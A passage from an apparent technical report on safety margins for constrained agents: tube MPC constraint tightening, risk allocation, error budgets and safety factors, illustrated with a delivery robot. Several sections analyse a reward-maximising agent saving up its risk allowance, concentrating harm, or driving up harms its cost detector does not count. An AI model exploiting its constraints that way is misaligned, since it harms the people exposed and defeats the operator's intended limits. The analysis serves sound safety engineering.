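True violations fell to zero, but the combined cost could not reach its limit of zero because the function that keeps the extra cost from going negative always returns a positive number. So both the negative limits and the learned cost gave PPO-Lagrangian a constraint it could not satisfy, but only the learned cost worked. A lower limit raises the penalty for the same events, and the agent has few to learn from once violations are rare. The learned cost begins beside the hazard, so it gives the agent feedback on every close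 pass. The agents therefore kept clear of hazards under constant pressure from a constraint they were still violating. Where agents could satisfy a constraint on the combined cost, as in the circle tasks of Achiam and colleagues, they used up that budget too.

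## Constraint tightening in robust model predictive control

The margins in constrained reinforcement learning allow for what an agent has not yet learned. Control engineers usually start with a good model, but wind, friction and uneven ground keep pushing the system away from its plan. The engineers calculate the margin from how far these disturbances can push the system, given the corrections it will make along the way.

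In control papers, "cost" usually means the quantity that the controller minimises, such as distance from a target plus energy used. Because "cost" means harm in this report, that quantity is called the *performance penalty* below. The limits apply to the state of the system at every step, whereas a risk budget applies to a total.

### Plan, act, measure, plan again

*Model predictive control* (MPC) steers a system by repeated short-range planning. At each step, the controller measures the current state and uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over the next N steps, called the *horizon*. It carries out only the first action, then measures and plans again. The planning problem includes the system's constraints directly, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Sieber, Bennani and Zeilinger (2021), in *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control*, call MPC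 the principal control method for systems with constraints and credit this to faster embedded computers and better optimisation software.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving along a pavement. Let x be its distance in metres from the middle of the pavement towards the road, with the kerb at x = 1. If x exceeds 1, the robot clips the kerb. There are fewer pedestrians near the edge, so the robot makes the best time by driving as close to it as the limit allows. At each step it moves sideways by u, and the paving or the wind adds a push w of at most 0.1 in either direction:

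next x = x + u + w

A planner that ignores w will send the robot to exactly x = 1, and the first push towards the road will take it past that limit. Replanning comes too late, because the new plan starts after the push. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, 2019) notes that ordinary MPC often tolerates some disturbance without any special design, but that under hard limits on the state this tolerance can be arbitrarily small or absent. The planner can also be left with no valid plan. At x = 1.05, every path breaks the limit because its starting point is already past x = 1.

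One remedy is to plan against every possible sequence of pushes. Even if the planner considers only the largest push in each direction, a horizon of 20 steps has about a million sequences. The planner also needs a rule for reacting to pushes, because a fixed list of moves would be far too conservative. Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* that finding the best such rule is NP-hard, and so in practice intractable for large problems, even when the model is exact and only the pushes are unknown. Instead of searching for the best rule, constraint tightening fixes a simple one in advance and then solves an ordinary planning problem with stricter limits.

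### Deriving the tightened limits

The derivation splits the real position x into a *nominal* position z, where the robot would be if there were no pushes, and an error e = x − z. The nominal position follows the planned moves v:

next z = z + v

The real robot makes the planned move and also undoes half of its current error, so u = v − 0.5e. Subtracting the nominal position from the real one gives

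next e = (x + v − 0.5e + w) − (z + v) = 0.5e + w

The planned moves cancel out, so the error depends only on the pushes and the correction rule. An engineer can therefore calculate the largest possible error before the robot sets off.

If the plan starts from the measured position, the error starts at 0. After one step it is at most 0.1. After two it is at most half of that plus a new push, or 0.15, and after three it is at most 0.175. It approaches 0.2, where halving removes exactly as much as the next push can add. Subtracting each figure from 1 gives the limits on the plan:

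| Steps ahead | Largest error | Limit on the planned position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| many | approaches 0.2 | approaches 0.8 |

If the plan puts the robot at 0.85 or less after two steps, its actual position will be 1 or less, whatever the pushes are.

The margins stay small mostly because of the feedback correction. Without it, the errors would add up to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and ten steps ahead the plan would have to keep to the middle of the pavement. For this reason, Köhler and colleagues describe methods that assume no stabilising feedback as very conservative over long horizons.

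Corrections also use some of the available steering. If the robot can move at most 0.3 sideways in one step, the plan must reserve enough of that movement to undo half of the largest error possible at that step. The reserve is 0 at first, then 0.05 and 0.075, and approaches 0.1, so the limit on planned moves starts at 0.3, falls to 0.25 and 0.225, and approaches 0.2.

In a system with several state variables, the largest error becomes a set of possible errors. Sieber, Zanelli and colleagues (2021), in *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC*, write the system as x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are matrices, x⁺ is the next state and w comes from a known bounded set W. With a correction rule K, the error follows e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w. The errors reachable after i steps form the set

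F_i = W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ … ⊕ (A + BK)^(i−1) W

where ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. If X is the set of permitted states, the plan must satisfy

z_i ∈ X ⊖ F_i

The set X ⊖ F_i contains the states that stay inside X after adding any error in F_i. For the pavement robot, A = B = 1 and K = −0.5. The error sets form a tube around the planned path, so engineers call this family of methods *tube MPC*.

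### Why a permitted plan still exists at the next step

The tightened limits protect the robot as long as it follows one plan, but an MPC controller replaces its plan after every step. The controller therefore also needs *recursive feasibility*, which means that if a permitted plan exists now, one will exist at the next step, whatever disturbance occurs. By induction, a controller that starts with a permitted plan will always have one.

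The proof builds a new plan from the old one. Suppose the old plan was at its limits, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825, and the first push was the worst possible, +0.1, which puts the robot at 1.0. Half of the push will remain after one correction and a quarter after two, so the rest of the old plan shifts by 0.05 and then 0.025. The new plan is therefore 1.0, 0.9 and 0.85, which are exactly the limits for zero, one and two steps ahead. A smaller push would have left the plan below these limits. This works because each limit is lower than the one before by exactly what a worst-case push still contributes at that point.

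The new plan is still one step short because the old one ended a step earlier. Designers therefore require every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a region in which some simple rule keeps the system within its limits from then on. Here the rule could be to move a fifth of the way to the middle of the pavement at each step. From 0.85, the robot would move 0.17, which the steering limits allow, and reach 0.68, well inside the limit of 0.825 for three steps ahead.

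Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, showed that suitably restricted constraints give a predictive controller this protection against every disturbance within the assumed bound. The result holds only if the system starts from a state that has a permitted plan, so it does not cover a robot set down in the road at x = 1.2.

### Growing margins and constant tubes

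Chisci and colleagues' tightening grows along the horizon, as in the table. The other standard form, developed in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005), gives the tube its full width from the start. For the pavement robot, the margin is then 0.2 at every step, so the planned position can never exceed 0.8. In exchange, the optimiser may choose any nominal starting point within 0.2 of the measured position, instead of having to start the plan exactly there.

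With the growing margin, replanning releases whatever part of the margin the disturbance did not use. The limit of 0.85 for two steps ahead holds back 0.15. Of this, 0.1 covers the second push, and 0.05 covers what will remain of the first. After one step the robot has measured its position, so the first push is no longer unknown:

- If the push was +0.1, the corrected old plan leads to 0.9. The new limit for that step is also 0.9, so the push has used the whole 0.05.
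- If there was no push, the old plan still leads to 0.85, and the robot can now aim 0.05 closer to the kerb.
- If the push was −0.1, the old plan leads to 0.8, and the robot can aim 0.1 closer.

In all three cases the robot aims for 0.9 again. The stricter limits later in the horizon affect the later part of each plan, but the robot replaces that part before reaching it. Its actual position varies between 0.8 and 1.0, and averages 0.9 if the pushes average to zero.

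Under the constant tube, the closest allowed plan to the kerb stays at 0.8. The real robot moves between 0.6 and 1.0 and averages 0.8. Both designs keep the robot off the kerb under the same pushes, but the constant tube keeps it 10 centimetres further away on average.

The growing form's terminal set has to withstand disturbances, which makes it harder to compute. Sieber, Zanelli and colleagues contrast this drawback with a weakness of the constant tube, which does not allow full steering at the first step. The pavement robot's planned moves, for example, would be capped at 0.2 from the start.

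The better form depends on the measure. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier comparison in which the growing form performed slightly better. But when Sieber, Zanelli and colleagues tested a system with two state variables, the constant tube had a clearly larger *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the controller can bring the system to its target.

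Neither form needs much more computation than ordinary MPC, because the error sets are computed beforehand. Raković and Mayne (2005) describe the online problem for their tube controller as a standard quadratic program, marginally more complex than the one for a system without disturbances.

### Who uses the margin

Under either form of tightening, the robot aims exactly at the effective limit, which is 0.9, or 0.8 under the constant tube, and would aim higher if the limit allowed it. The distance from there to the kerb is reserved for the disturbance, and no reward lets the planner use it. If driving near the kerb became twice as valuable, the robot would still aim at 0.9. Tightening does move the edge for the plan, as the objection says, but it doesn't move the kerb, which the robot reaches only when a push is as large as the assumed maximum.

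The disturbance determines the actual slack at each step. If it is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and +0.1 m, the robot stays an average of 0.1 m from the kerb and comes within 1 cm of it on one step in twenty.

Most tests in this literature are less demanding on the margin than the pavement robot's task. They steer a system to a target well inside the limits, so the limits matter only on the way there. An agent whose best operating point is at the limit stays there, so every push tests the assumed bound.

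Suppose the engineers were wrong and w can reach 0.15. Under the growing form, the robot aims at 0.9, and a push of 0.15 takes it to 1.05. If pushes are spread evenly between −0.15 and +0.15 and the robot keeps aiming at 0.9, it hits the kerb on one step in six. Recursive feasibility also fails, because no permitted plan starts at 1.05. Under the constant tube, a push of 0.15 takes the robot from 0.8 to only 0.95. It goes over the kerb, to 1.025, if a second push of 0.15 follows immediately, because half of the first push still remains.

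With the correct bound, the same derivation gives errors of 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625, approaching 0.3, and planned limits of 0.85, 0.775 and 0.7375, approaching 0.7. Every margin grows by half, in proportion to the bound.

Overestimating the disturbance bound wastes usable space. If real pushes never exceed 0.05, a robot designed for 0.1 never gets past 0.95 and leaves a 5-centimetre strip of pavement unused. Replanning does not recover this strip, because measuring the last push does not reduce the reserve needed for the next one. Engineers who set the bound at the worst gust on record lose this space on every ordinary day, which is one reason some designs limit the probability of a violation instead.

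Practical controllers need a fallback for when the bound fails. Bujarbaruah and colleagues provide a safe backup policy for when the planning problem has no solution. Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, replace hard limits on the state with steep penalties for exceeding them, so that the planner always returns a plan.

Fici and colleagues worked with a small balancing robot on two wheels. They assumed a disturbance of at most 0.075 volts on a motor input that can reach 2.2 volts. Their tube follows the same kind of recursion as the pavement robot's:

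next error bound = 0.815 × error bound + first-step bound

Each correction here removes less than a fifth of the error bound, so by the end of the 20-step horizon the tube is more than five times as wide as after the first step. The pavement robot's corrections each remove half of the error bound, so its tube never reaches twice its first-step width.

In simulation, the balancing robot recovered from 58.48% of 5,000 random starting states under each of three controllers: MPC with tightened limits, MPC without tightening, and a fixed feedback rule that does no planning. Tightening therefore did not measurably change the range of states from which the robot could recover. The comparison is weak evidence about safety margins, though, because it did not count how often the robot exceeded its limits.

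Fici and colleagues ran only the fixed rule on the physical robot, which they disturbed with voltage pulses of up to 1.4 volts. The robot recovered when tracking a speed of 0.5 metres per second but lost its balance at 1 metre per second. The largest pulses were almost 19 times the disturbance assumed in the tightened design, so that controller's guarantee would not have covered them.

### Margins that depend on the plan

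Using a single bound on w means assuming that the pushes don't depend on what the robot does. Suppose uneven paving throws the robot further off course at higher speeds, so that w is at most 0.05 plus 0.05 times its speed in metres per second. At 1 metre per second the bound is 0.1 and the robot can aim at 0.9, but at 3 metres per second the bound is 0.2 and it can aim only at 0.8. A robot with a fixed bound of 0.1, measured at walking pace, would lose its guarantee once it learned to drive faster for more reward.

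Köhler and colleagues let the disturbance bound vary with the state and the action. They add the tube's width to the planning problem as a variable, so the optimiser computes the margin together with the plan. The bound must hold for the planned state and for every nearby state the system might actually be in, since a disturbance could have pushed it into rougher conditions than the plan passes through. With these margins, the robot can slow down to drive closer to the kerb, or keep its distance and drive faster. Köhler and colleagues say their controller avoids highly uncertain regions, which it does because the wider margins there leave plans less room.

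Errors in the model have a similar effect. If the robot's sideways moves can differ from the command by up to 10%, a larger move needs a larger margin. To stay off the kerb after one step, the robot must satisfy

x + u + 0.1|u| + 0.1 ≤ 1

From x = 0.6 it can move by 0.273 and aim at 0.873. From x = 0.8 it can aim at 0.891, so it gets closest to the kerb by approaching in small moves.

Bujarbaruah and colleagues handle external disturbances and model errors together for linear systems. They do the heaviest computation in advance, bounding how far model errors can distort any nominal path, and leave the part of the calculation that depends on the chosen plan to the online optimiser. In simulation, their controller computed its actions 3 to 20 times faster than an earlier tube method, and its region of attraction was about 4% larger.

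### Paying less for the same protection

Much of the later work is on shrinking the margin without weakening the guarantee, usually with a better correction rule. Halving the error at every step is simple, but it never fully removes the effect of a push, so the errors can add up to 0.2. The pavement robot could instead undo half of each push at the next step and the other half at the step after. A push of 0.1 would then contribute 0.1, 0.05 and nothing after that, so the error would never exceed 0.15 and the planned limit would never fall below 0.85.

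Sieber, Zanelli and colleagues require the effect of each disturbance to disappear completely after a fixed number of steps, so the tube stops growing at that point. This lets them combine a growing tube with the simpler terminal set that the constant tube allows. They calculated such tubes in advance and compared the resulting controller with both older forms. Their controller covered a larger share of the permitted states at every disturbance level they tried, and it still found plans at levels where the older controllers could not. All three had similar performance penalties and took 5 to 6 milliseconds per step.

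Parsi and colleagues search for the correction rule that minimises the total tightening. They do this once, before the system starts, so the online problem is no larger than in ordinary MPC. On two simulated chains of springs and masses, their controller ran about ten times as fast as one that re-optimises the corrections at every step. It also had a larger region of attraction than tube MPC with a fixed rule, once they required that no individual tightening be larger than under that method. Without this requirement, the region was smaller with a 15-step horizon on the simpler system, because the total tightening is only a rough guide to the region's size. Performance penalties on that system were within 0.5% of each other, so the gain was in the number of states from which the controller could start.

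Sieber, Bennani and Zeilinger optimise the corrections online, together with the plan. Their test system has two state variables, each with its own disturbance. They ran 10,000 random disturbance sequences from one starting state, and in a separate test raised the bound on the first disturbance until no starting state had a permitted plan:

| Correction rule | Mean performance penalty | Mean computing time | Bound at which no plan exists |
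|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 30.44 | 6.9 ms | 0.13 |
| Optimised online, in a restricted form | 26.38 | 33.5 ms | 0.15 |
| Optimised online, without that restriction | 24.61 | 53.2 ms | 0.16 |

The restricted form lowered the penalty by 13% and took about five times the computing time, while full optimisation lowered it by 19% and took nearly eight times as long. The last column shows what happens when a designer responds to doubt by assuming ever larger disturbances. Eventually the margin fills the whole permitted region. A better correction rule allows for larger disturbances before this happens, but does not prevent it.

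They also observed that the system passed closer to its limits under the two optimised rules than under the fixed one. This adds no risk of violation for disturbances within the bound, but it removes the extra margin that a less efficient design would have against a disturbance outside it. In the pavement example, the controller with the original constant tube plans for 0.8, so a single unforeseen push of 0.15 leaves the robot 5 centimetres from the kerb. With the two-step correction, a constant tube needs a width of only 0.15, so the controller plans for 0.85 and the same push takes the robot right to the edge.

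## Designs that hand unused allowance back to the agent

In tube MPC, a better correction rule reduces the protection the system needs, so the margin shrinks. Some designers regard unused allowance as waste and try to recover it even when the system still needs the same protection.

The argument for these designs starts from how the operator chose the limit. Suppose the delivery robot's operator weighed deliveries against accidents and decided that preventing an incident is worth 1 unit of reward. The best limit is then 100 incidents per million trips, because allowing the hundredth incident adds exactly 1 unit of reward. A robot that stops at 64 prevents 36 incidents, worth 36 units, but gives up 40 units of reward, a net loss of 4.

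Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on running large online services, applies the same reasoning to reliability. Each further step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before, and it takes engineers away from building features. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. For a service with $1 million in revenue, raising the share of successful requests from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that. Google therefore tries to beat its availability targets only slightly, and views a target as "both a minimum and a maximum".

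This works only if the limit is the best amount of harm. If the limit is the most harm anyone will tolerate, slack is valuable. In the earlier case where each incident does 2 units of harm, stopping at 64 raises the net value of the robot's work from 0 to 32. An operator who is unsure which case applies could lose 4 units by leaving the slack alone, or 32 by removing it.

### Dividing a probability of failure among hazards

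The tubes in the previous section reserve room for the worst possible push. If pushes follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), they have no maximum size, so no margin can rule out failure. Designers then use a *chance constraint*, which caps the probability of failure. The risk budget d becomes a probability, such as 1% per trip.

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, use the example of a racing car to distinguish two kinds of chance constraint. An individual chance constraint limits the probability of hitting the wall at each moment. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of hitting it at any point between the start and the goal. The joint constraint is more natural for an operator but hard to compute, because it depends on all the errors along the route at once.

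The usual way round this is to give each hazard a share of the budget, using the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several failures happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With n hazards and shares d₁ to d_n, the plan respects the joint limit if each hazard stays within its share and

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n ≤ d

Each share then determines a margin:

mᵢ = z(dᵢ) × σᵢ

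Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the position error at hazard i, and z(dᵢ) is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with probability dᵢ. The planner keeps its intended path at least mᵢ away from the hazard. This is also constraint tightening, but the margin is based on a tolerated probability instead of a worst case.

Suppose the robot passes ten hazards on a trip, and its position error at each has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the operator splits the 1% equally, each hazard gets 0.1% and z is 3.09, so the robot has to plan for a gap of 31 centimetres at each one.

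Eight of the ten hazards may be so far from any sensible route that they pose almost no risk to the robot. The robot then uses its share of the budget only at the other two, so the total probability of failure is about 0.2%. The remaining 0.8% is slack that exists only because the operator divided the budget equally.

### Iterative risk allocation

Ono and Williams call the choice of shares *risk allocation*, and their method moves the unused shares to the hazards where they improve the plan. It works as follows:

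1. Give every hazard an equal share, and find the best plan under the resulting margins.
2. Sort the hazards into those that bind, where the plan runs right up to the margin, and those with room to spare.
3. At each hazard with room to spare, lower the share towards the risk rᵢ that the plan really runs there: new dᵢ = α × dᵢ + (1 − α) × rᵢ, with α between 0 and 1.
4. Add up the freed risk and divide it equally among the binding hazards, whose margins shrink.
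5. Find the best plan again, and repeat until it stops improving.

No round can make the plan worse. The third step tightens only constraints that have slack, so the current plan remains allowed, and the fourth loosens constraints, which can only add options. The procedure also ends if every hazard's constraint binds, since there is then no unused risk to reallocate, or if none binds, since the risk budget is then not limiting the plan.

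With α fixed at 0.7, and the risk at the eight distant hazards rounded to zero, the robot's shares change like this:

| Round | Share of each distant hazard | Share of each binding hazard | Margin at the binding hazards | Total probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.2% |
| After one round | 0.07% | 0.22% | 2.85σ | 0.44% |
| After two rounds | 0.049% | 0.304% | 2.74σ | 0.61% |
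| Many rounds | approaches 0 | approaches 0.5% | approaches 2.58σ | approaches 1% |

The gap the robot keeps from the two binding hazards shrinks by only a sixth, from 31 to 26 centimetres, but the probability of failure is five times as high because the tail of a Gaussian distribution is so thin.

The robot learns nothing during these rounds. Its sensors, the hazards and the error stay the same, and only the allocation of the risk allowance changes. Replanning in MPC, by contrast, releases margin because the controller has measured a push that used to be unknown. The method has the same effect as boundary-seeking policy gradient, which raises an agent's cost towards its limit, but it works on a plan rather than a trained policy.

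### What the recovered risk bought

Ono and Williams tested their algorithm, IRA, on 237 random problems. A simulated vehicle had to stay between an upper and a lower bound for ten steps, with as little control effort as possible and at most a 5% chance of breaking a bound. Their comparison included *ellipsoidal relaxation*, which replaces the joint constraint with a much stricter one that is easy to compute, and *particle control*, which optimises the plan against a large sample of random disturbances. It also included a standard optimiser for the shares, the subgradient method, which they ran for 300 iterations. The averages for these methods were:

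| Method | Control effort | Probability of failure | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRA | 0.0906 | 3.78% | 0.33 s |
| Subgradient method, shrinking steps | 0.0978 | 1.83% | 26.4 s |
| Particle control | 0.0959 | 2.81% | 212.2 s |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.3502 | below 0.001% | 0.05 s |

IRA needed about a quarter of the effort of ellipsoidal relaxation, but its plans failed thousands of times as often. Ono and Williams measure conservatism by how far the failure rate is from 5%, so the safest method ranks worst on their scale. An operator who was willing to accept a 5% failure rate would rank it the same way.

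On average, the subgradient method's plans failed about half as often as IRA's and needed only 8% more effort, so using the last two percentage points of risk reduced effort very little. The experiment did not test an equal split of risk, so it does not show how much of the gain over ellipsoidal relaxation came from moving risk between constraints.

Even IRA left 1.22 percentage points of the budget unused. One reason is that the union bound counts overlapping failures more than once. A vehicle that has drifted over a limit at one step will often still be over it at the next, and the sum counts both violations. IRA can also stop before it reaches the best allocation, although it rarely did much worse than the subgradient method in these tests.

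Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) later applied the idea, in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, to a spacecraft that has to approach another while staying within its line of sight. Their method also chooses how strongly the controller corrects errors. They report less conservative solutions than with equal shares of risk, and the controller tends to let the spacecraft's final position vary as widely as the constraints permit. They describe a good solution as one whose true risk is close to the risk allocated to it.

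The strongest practical argument for reallocating risk is that it can also make an otherwise impossible task possible. If one narrow gap on the route needs a 0.3% risk, an equal share of 0.1% leaves the planner with no permitted plan, even when the whole trip would use less than 1%. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) adapts risk allocation to this problem for robot arms. IRA needs a starting plan that satisfies every share, which is what the planner is trying to find. The adapted version therefore gives spare risk to the points on the path that exceed their shares, so that the planner needs fewer attempts.

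### Error budgets in software operations

Software teams do something similar with failures that have already happened. An *error budget* is the number of failures a service may have in a given period while still meeting its availability target. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) uses an online game as its example. If the service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks and its target is 99.9%, the budget is 1,000 errors.

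The team may use its error budget for releases. Changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood, so each release uses up some of the budget on average. Releases go ahead as long as the service meets its target. Once errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

Google introduced error budgets to settle a conflict between developers, who want to release features quickly, and the engineers responsible for reliability, who want fewer changes. Before, the outcome could depend on who negotiated better. With an error budget, both sides agree on a limit in advance, and the monitoring system measures how much of it has been used. In the simplest version, which Google calls "bang/bang" control, releases continue while budget remains and stop when it runs out. Like the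 multiplier methods whose penalty is zero below the limit, this version doesn't penalize errors until the budget is gone.

In practice, developers have a reason to leave some of the budget unused. A network outage they did not cause also uses it up, and an empty budget can stall their next launch. Google reports that developers themselves push for more testing or slower releases when the budget is nearly gone. They keep a reserve to avoid a launch freeze, so this incentive depends on someone having the authority to impose one. A team that has trouble launching features may also weaken the incentive by choosing to loosen the target.

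### Why Google took Chubby down on purpose

Google has also used up allowance that no team wanted to spend. Chubby is a lock service, which helps many computers coordinate their access to shared data. Marc Alvidrez, a Google engineer, explains in the company's book that the global version failed so rarely that other teams built services assuming it never would. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways that users could see. To keep Chubby from beating its availability target by much, the engineers deliberately took it down in any quarter when no real failure had pushed availability below the target.

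Google's *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter of the same book, confirms the planned outages and explains that users generally build on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised. Google Cloud describes a second case, involving test servers with so little promised support that they could be down for 48 hours before anyone had to start considering a repair. Experimental services that relied on these servers gradually became critical, and a few hours of downtime then caused widespread alarm. Google responded by planning an outage every quarter.

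In both cases other people had already used up the slack. Chubby failed less often than promised, but each failure did more damage as more services came to depend on Chubby, so the low failure count made the whole system look safer than it was. A planned outage exposes such dependencies early, when engineers are ready for it.

This is a better reason for using allowance than the extra reward an agent could earn with it, but it applies to few kinds of harm. A short outage is reversible and teaches the affected teams something they can act on. Keeping people alert would not justify letting a robot hit a pedestrian.

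In the same chapter, Google advises teams to keep a margin by setting a stricter target internally than the one they advertise, so that they can respond to problems before users notice. If the game service's developers advertised 99.9% but aimed for 99.95% internally, they could allow 500 errors per million requests and keep the other 500 as a margin. They would still use up the stricter limit, and the planned outages would keep users from relying on much better service than that.

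### Carrying unused budget forward

A design can also let the agent save unused allowance for later. Suppose the robot's operator permits 10 incidents a week and lets the robot carry over whatever it does not use. If the robot causes 4 incidents a week for nine weeks, it saves 54, so it may cause 64 in the tenth week.

An agent that maximises reward may plan to do this. Suppose the most reward a robot can earn in a week with c incidents is 20√c, except in the tenth week, just before a holiday, when deliveries are worth four times as much. The best way to spend 100 incidents over the ten weeks is then 4 in each ordinary week and 64 in the last. At that point, one more incident would add about 5 units of reward in any week, so the robot gains nothing by moving incidents between weeks. Its total reward is 1,000, compared with about 822 if it had to stay within 10 incidents every week.

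The robot used 40% of its allowance in the first nine weeks because it was saving the rest for a week in which taking risks brought more reward. An inspector who saw only those nine weeks might think it was cautious. A limit on the total over an episode, as in a CMDP, allows the same behaviour within the episode, since the agent can take less risk at some steps and more at others.

*RADMPC* (Huang, Ayton and Williams, 2019) describes a multi-vehicle planner that carries unused risk allowance forward. The vehicles share a "risk pool". At each step, the method plans one vehicle's route with an equal share of the pool, carries out only the first move, and subtracts only the risk allocated to that move. The rest remains available for later moves and for the other vehicles. Once a vehicle reaches its goal, the remaining vehicles divide the pool among themselves.

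The method subtracts the risk of a move from the risk budget even if nothing goes wrong, whereas an error budget counts only failures that happen. Under an error budget, a team that makes a reckless release and gets lucky has as much budget left as a team that tested carefully, and may conclude that it can take another chance.

Expiry limits how much an agent can save. Thurgood's policy counts only the last four weeks. If the robot had a limit of 40 incidents in any four weeks, using 4 in each of the previous three weeks would leave 28 for the tenth week, less than half of the 64 that unlimited carry-over allows. The policy also has a rule against using too much of the budget at once. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget (200 errors in the game example), the team must investigate it and fix the root cause, even if budget remains.

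### When the surplus was protecting something

Returning slack is harmless if costs add up linearly, the operator measures them well, and the limit is the best amount of harm. For example, if every kerb a delivery robot clips does the same damage regardless of street or week, 100 clipped kerbs do the same total damage however the robot distributes them. Returning the slack then gets the operator more deliveries, with no more harm than the operator meant the limit to allow.

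The surplus matters when the estimates for different hazards share an error. Suppose the robot's position error is 12 centimetres, not 10, because of a fault in a sensor that it uses everywhere. Under the equal split, its planned gap of 31 centimetres is then 2.58 standard deviations. The risk at each of the two binding hazards is 0.5%, and the total is still 1%. After reallocation, the gap of 26 centimetres is only 2.15 standard deviations, and the total risk is about 3.2%. The 0.8% of "unused" budget was therefore enough to cover an error estimate that was too small by a sixth, and the reallocation removed that protection without anyone deciding to give it up.

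The union bound holds even when failures tend to happen together, but only if the separate probabilities are right. It therefore does not protect against a common fault, which makes many of those probabilities wrong in the same direction. If the faults at different hazards were unrelated, some would make the robot too cautious and partly offset the others.

Returning slack can also do damage when concentrated harm is worse than the same amount spread out. If the harm done in a week grows with the square of the number of incidents, because repair crews and hospitals can handle only so many at once, ten weeks with 10 incidents each do 1,000 units of harm. Nine weeks with 4 incidents each and one with 64 also total 100 incidents, but do 4,240 units of harm. Google similarly points out that a steady low rate of errors and an occasional complete outage can produce the same number of errors but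 affect a business very differently.

Reallocation can also concentrate harm on particular people, because it assigns risk wherever that improves the plan most, regardless of who is exposed. If the two binding hazards are pedestrian crossings, people at those crossings face five times the risk they would under the equal split, while the total risk that the operator monitors stays within its limit.

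A designer can combine the joint limit with a cap on each hazard. With a joint limit of 1% and a cap of 0.2% per hazard, the robot can plan for a gap of 29 centimetres at the two crossings. As long as only these two hazards constrain the route, its total risk is 0.4% and the other 0.6% stays unused, however valuable the deliveries become. If the robot finds a faster route that runs close to five hazards, it can use the full 1% again.

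## Engineering safety factors against misestimated cost

The faulty sensor in the previous section made the robot's estimates too low at every hazard at once. Structural engineers guard against such errors by building things stronger than their calculations require. A structure's *safety factor* is its strength divided by its load. A beam that fails at 30 tonnes and never carries more than 10 has a safety factor of 3. Builders have always added some extra strength, but explicit numbers came late. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term to a manual of mechanics from 1858 and reports that a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension in the 1860s.

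For an agent with a risk budget, the limit takes the place of strength and estimated cost takes the place of load. The designer chooses a number k above 1 and requires that

k × estimated cost ≤ d

which is the same as requiring that estimated cost stay at or below d/k. A safety factor therefore gives the agent an effective limit of d/k. With k = 2, the delivery robot stops at an estimated 50 incidents per million trips and, if the estimate is right, earns about 141.

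Suppose a robot's true limit is 100 incidents, and a safety factor of 2 has it plan for an estimated 50. If it causes twice as many incidents as it estimates, it causes 100, which is just within the true limit. If it causes 2.5 times as many, it causes 125 and exceeds the limit. A safety factor of k covers only estimates that are too low by a factor of k or less.

When the estimate is right, a safety factor of k leaves the robot with a reward of 200/√k. A factor of 1.25, which is enough to correct for a detector that misses one incident in five, leaves about 179. A factor of 10 leaves 63, and a factor of 100 leaves 20. Toxicologists use factors of 100. According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 1954 setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive at one hundredth of a dose that did not harm laboratory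 animals. Toxicologists now usually explain this as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans, times another 10 for differences among humans.

### Factors, margins and hazards nobody counted

Any safety factor on a single budget has an equivalent margin. With d = 100, a factor of 2 and a margin of 50 stop the robot at the same point. They differ when the budget changes, and which one works better depends on the error. The detector might miss half of all incidents, or it might count everything except a depot where the robots always cause 50:

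| Budget | Error in the count | Real cost with k = 2 | Real cost with m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | misses half | 60 | 20 |
| 60 | misses a fixed 50 | 80 | 60 |
| 100 | misses half | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | misses a fixed 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | misses half | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 1,000 | misses a fixed 50 | 550 | 1,000 |

A safety factor suits an error that grows with the estimate, while a safety margin suits an error of constant size. Air traffic controllers, for example, use a margin when they keep aircraft a minimum distance apart.

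Neither protects against an uncounted hazard that can grow. Suppose the detector records collisions but not the times a robot blocks a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement. The estimated cost of these blockages is zero, and multiplying it by k still gives zero. If there are 40 blockages per million trips, the half of the budget that the factor holds back happens to be enough to cover them. But if narrow streets are faster, the robot may use them more often and cause 400 blockages per million trips, none of which would count toward its constraint.

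This seems to conflict with what engineers expect of safety factors. According to Hansson, the factors compensate for five sources of failure: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Unknown failure mechanisms are left out of the estimate, so it is unclear how a factor can cover them.

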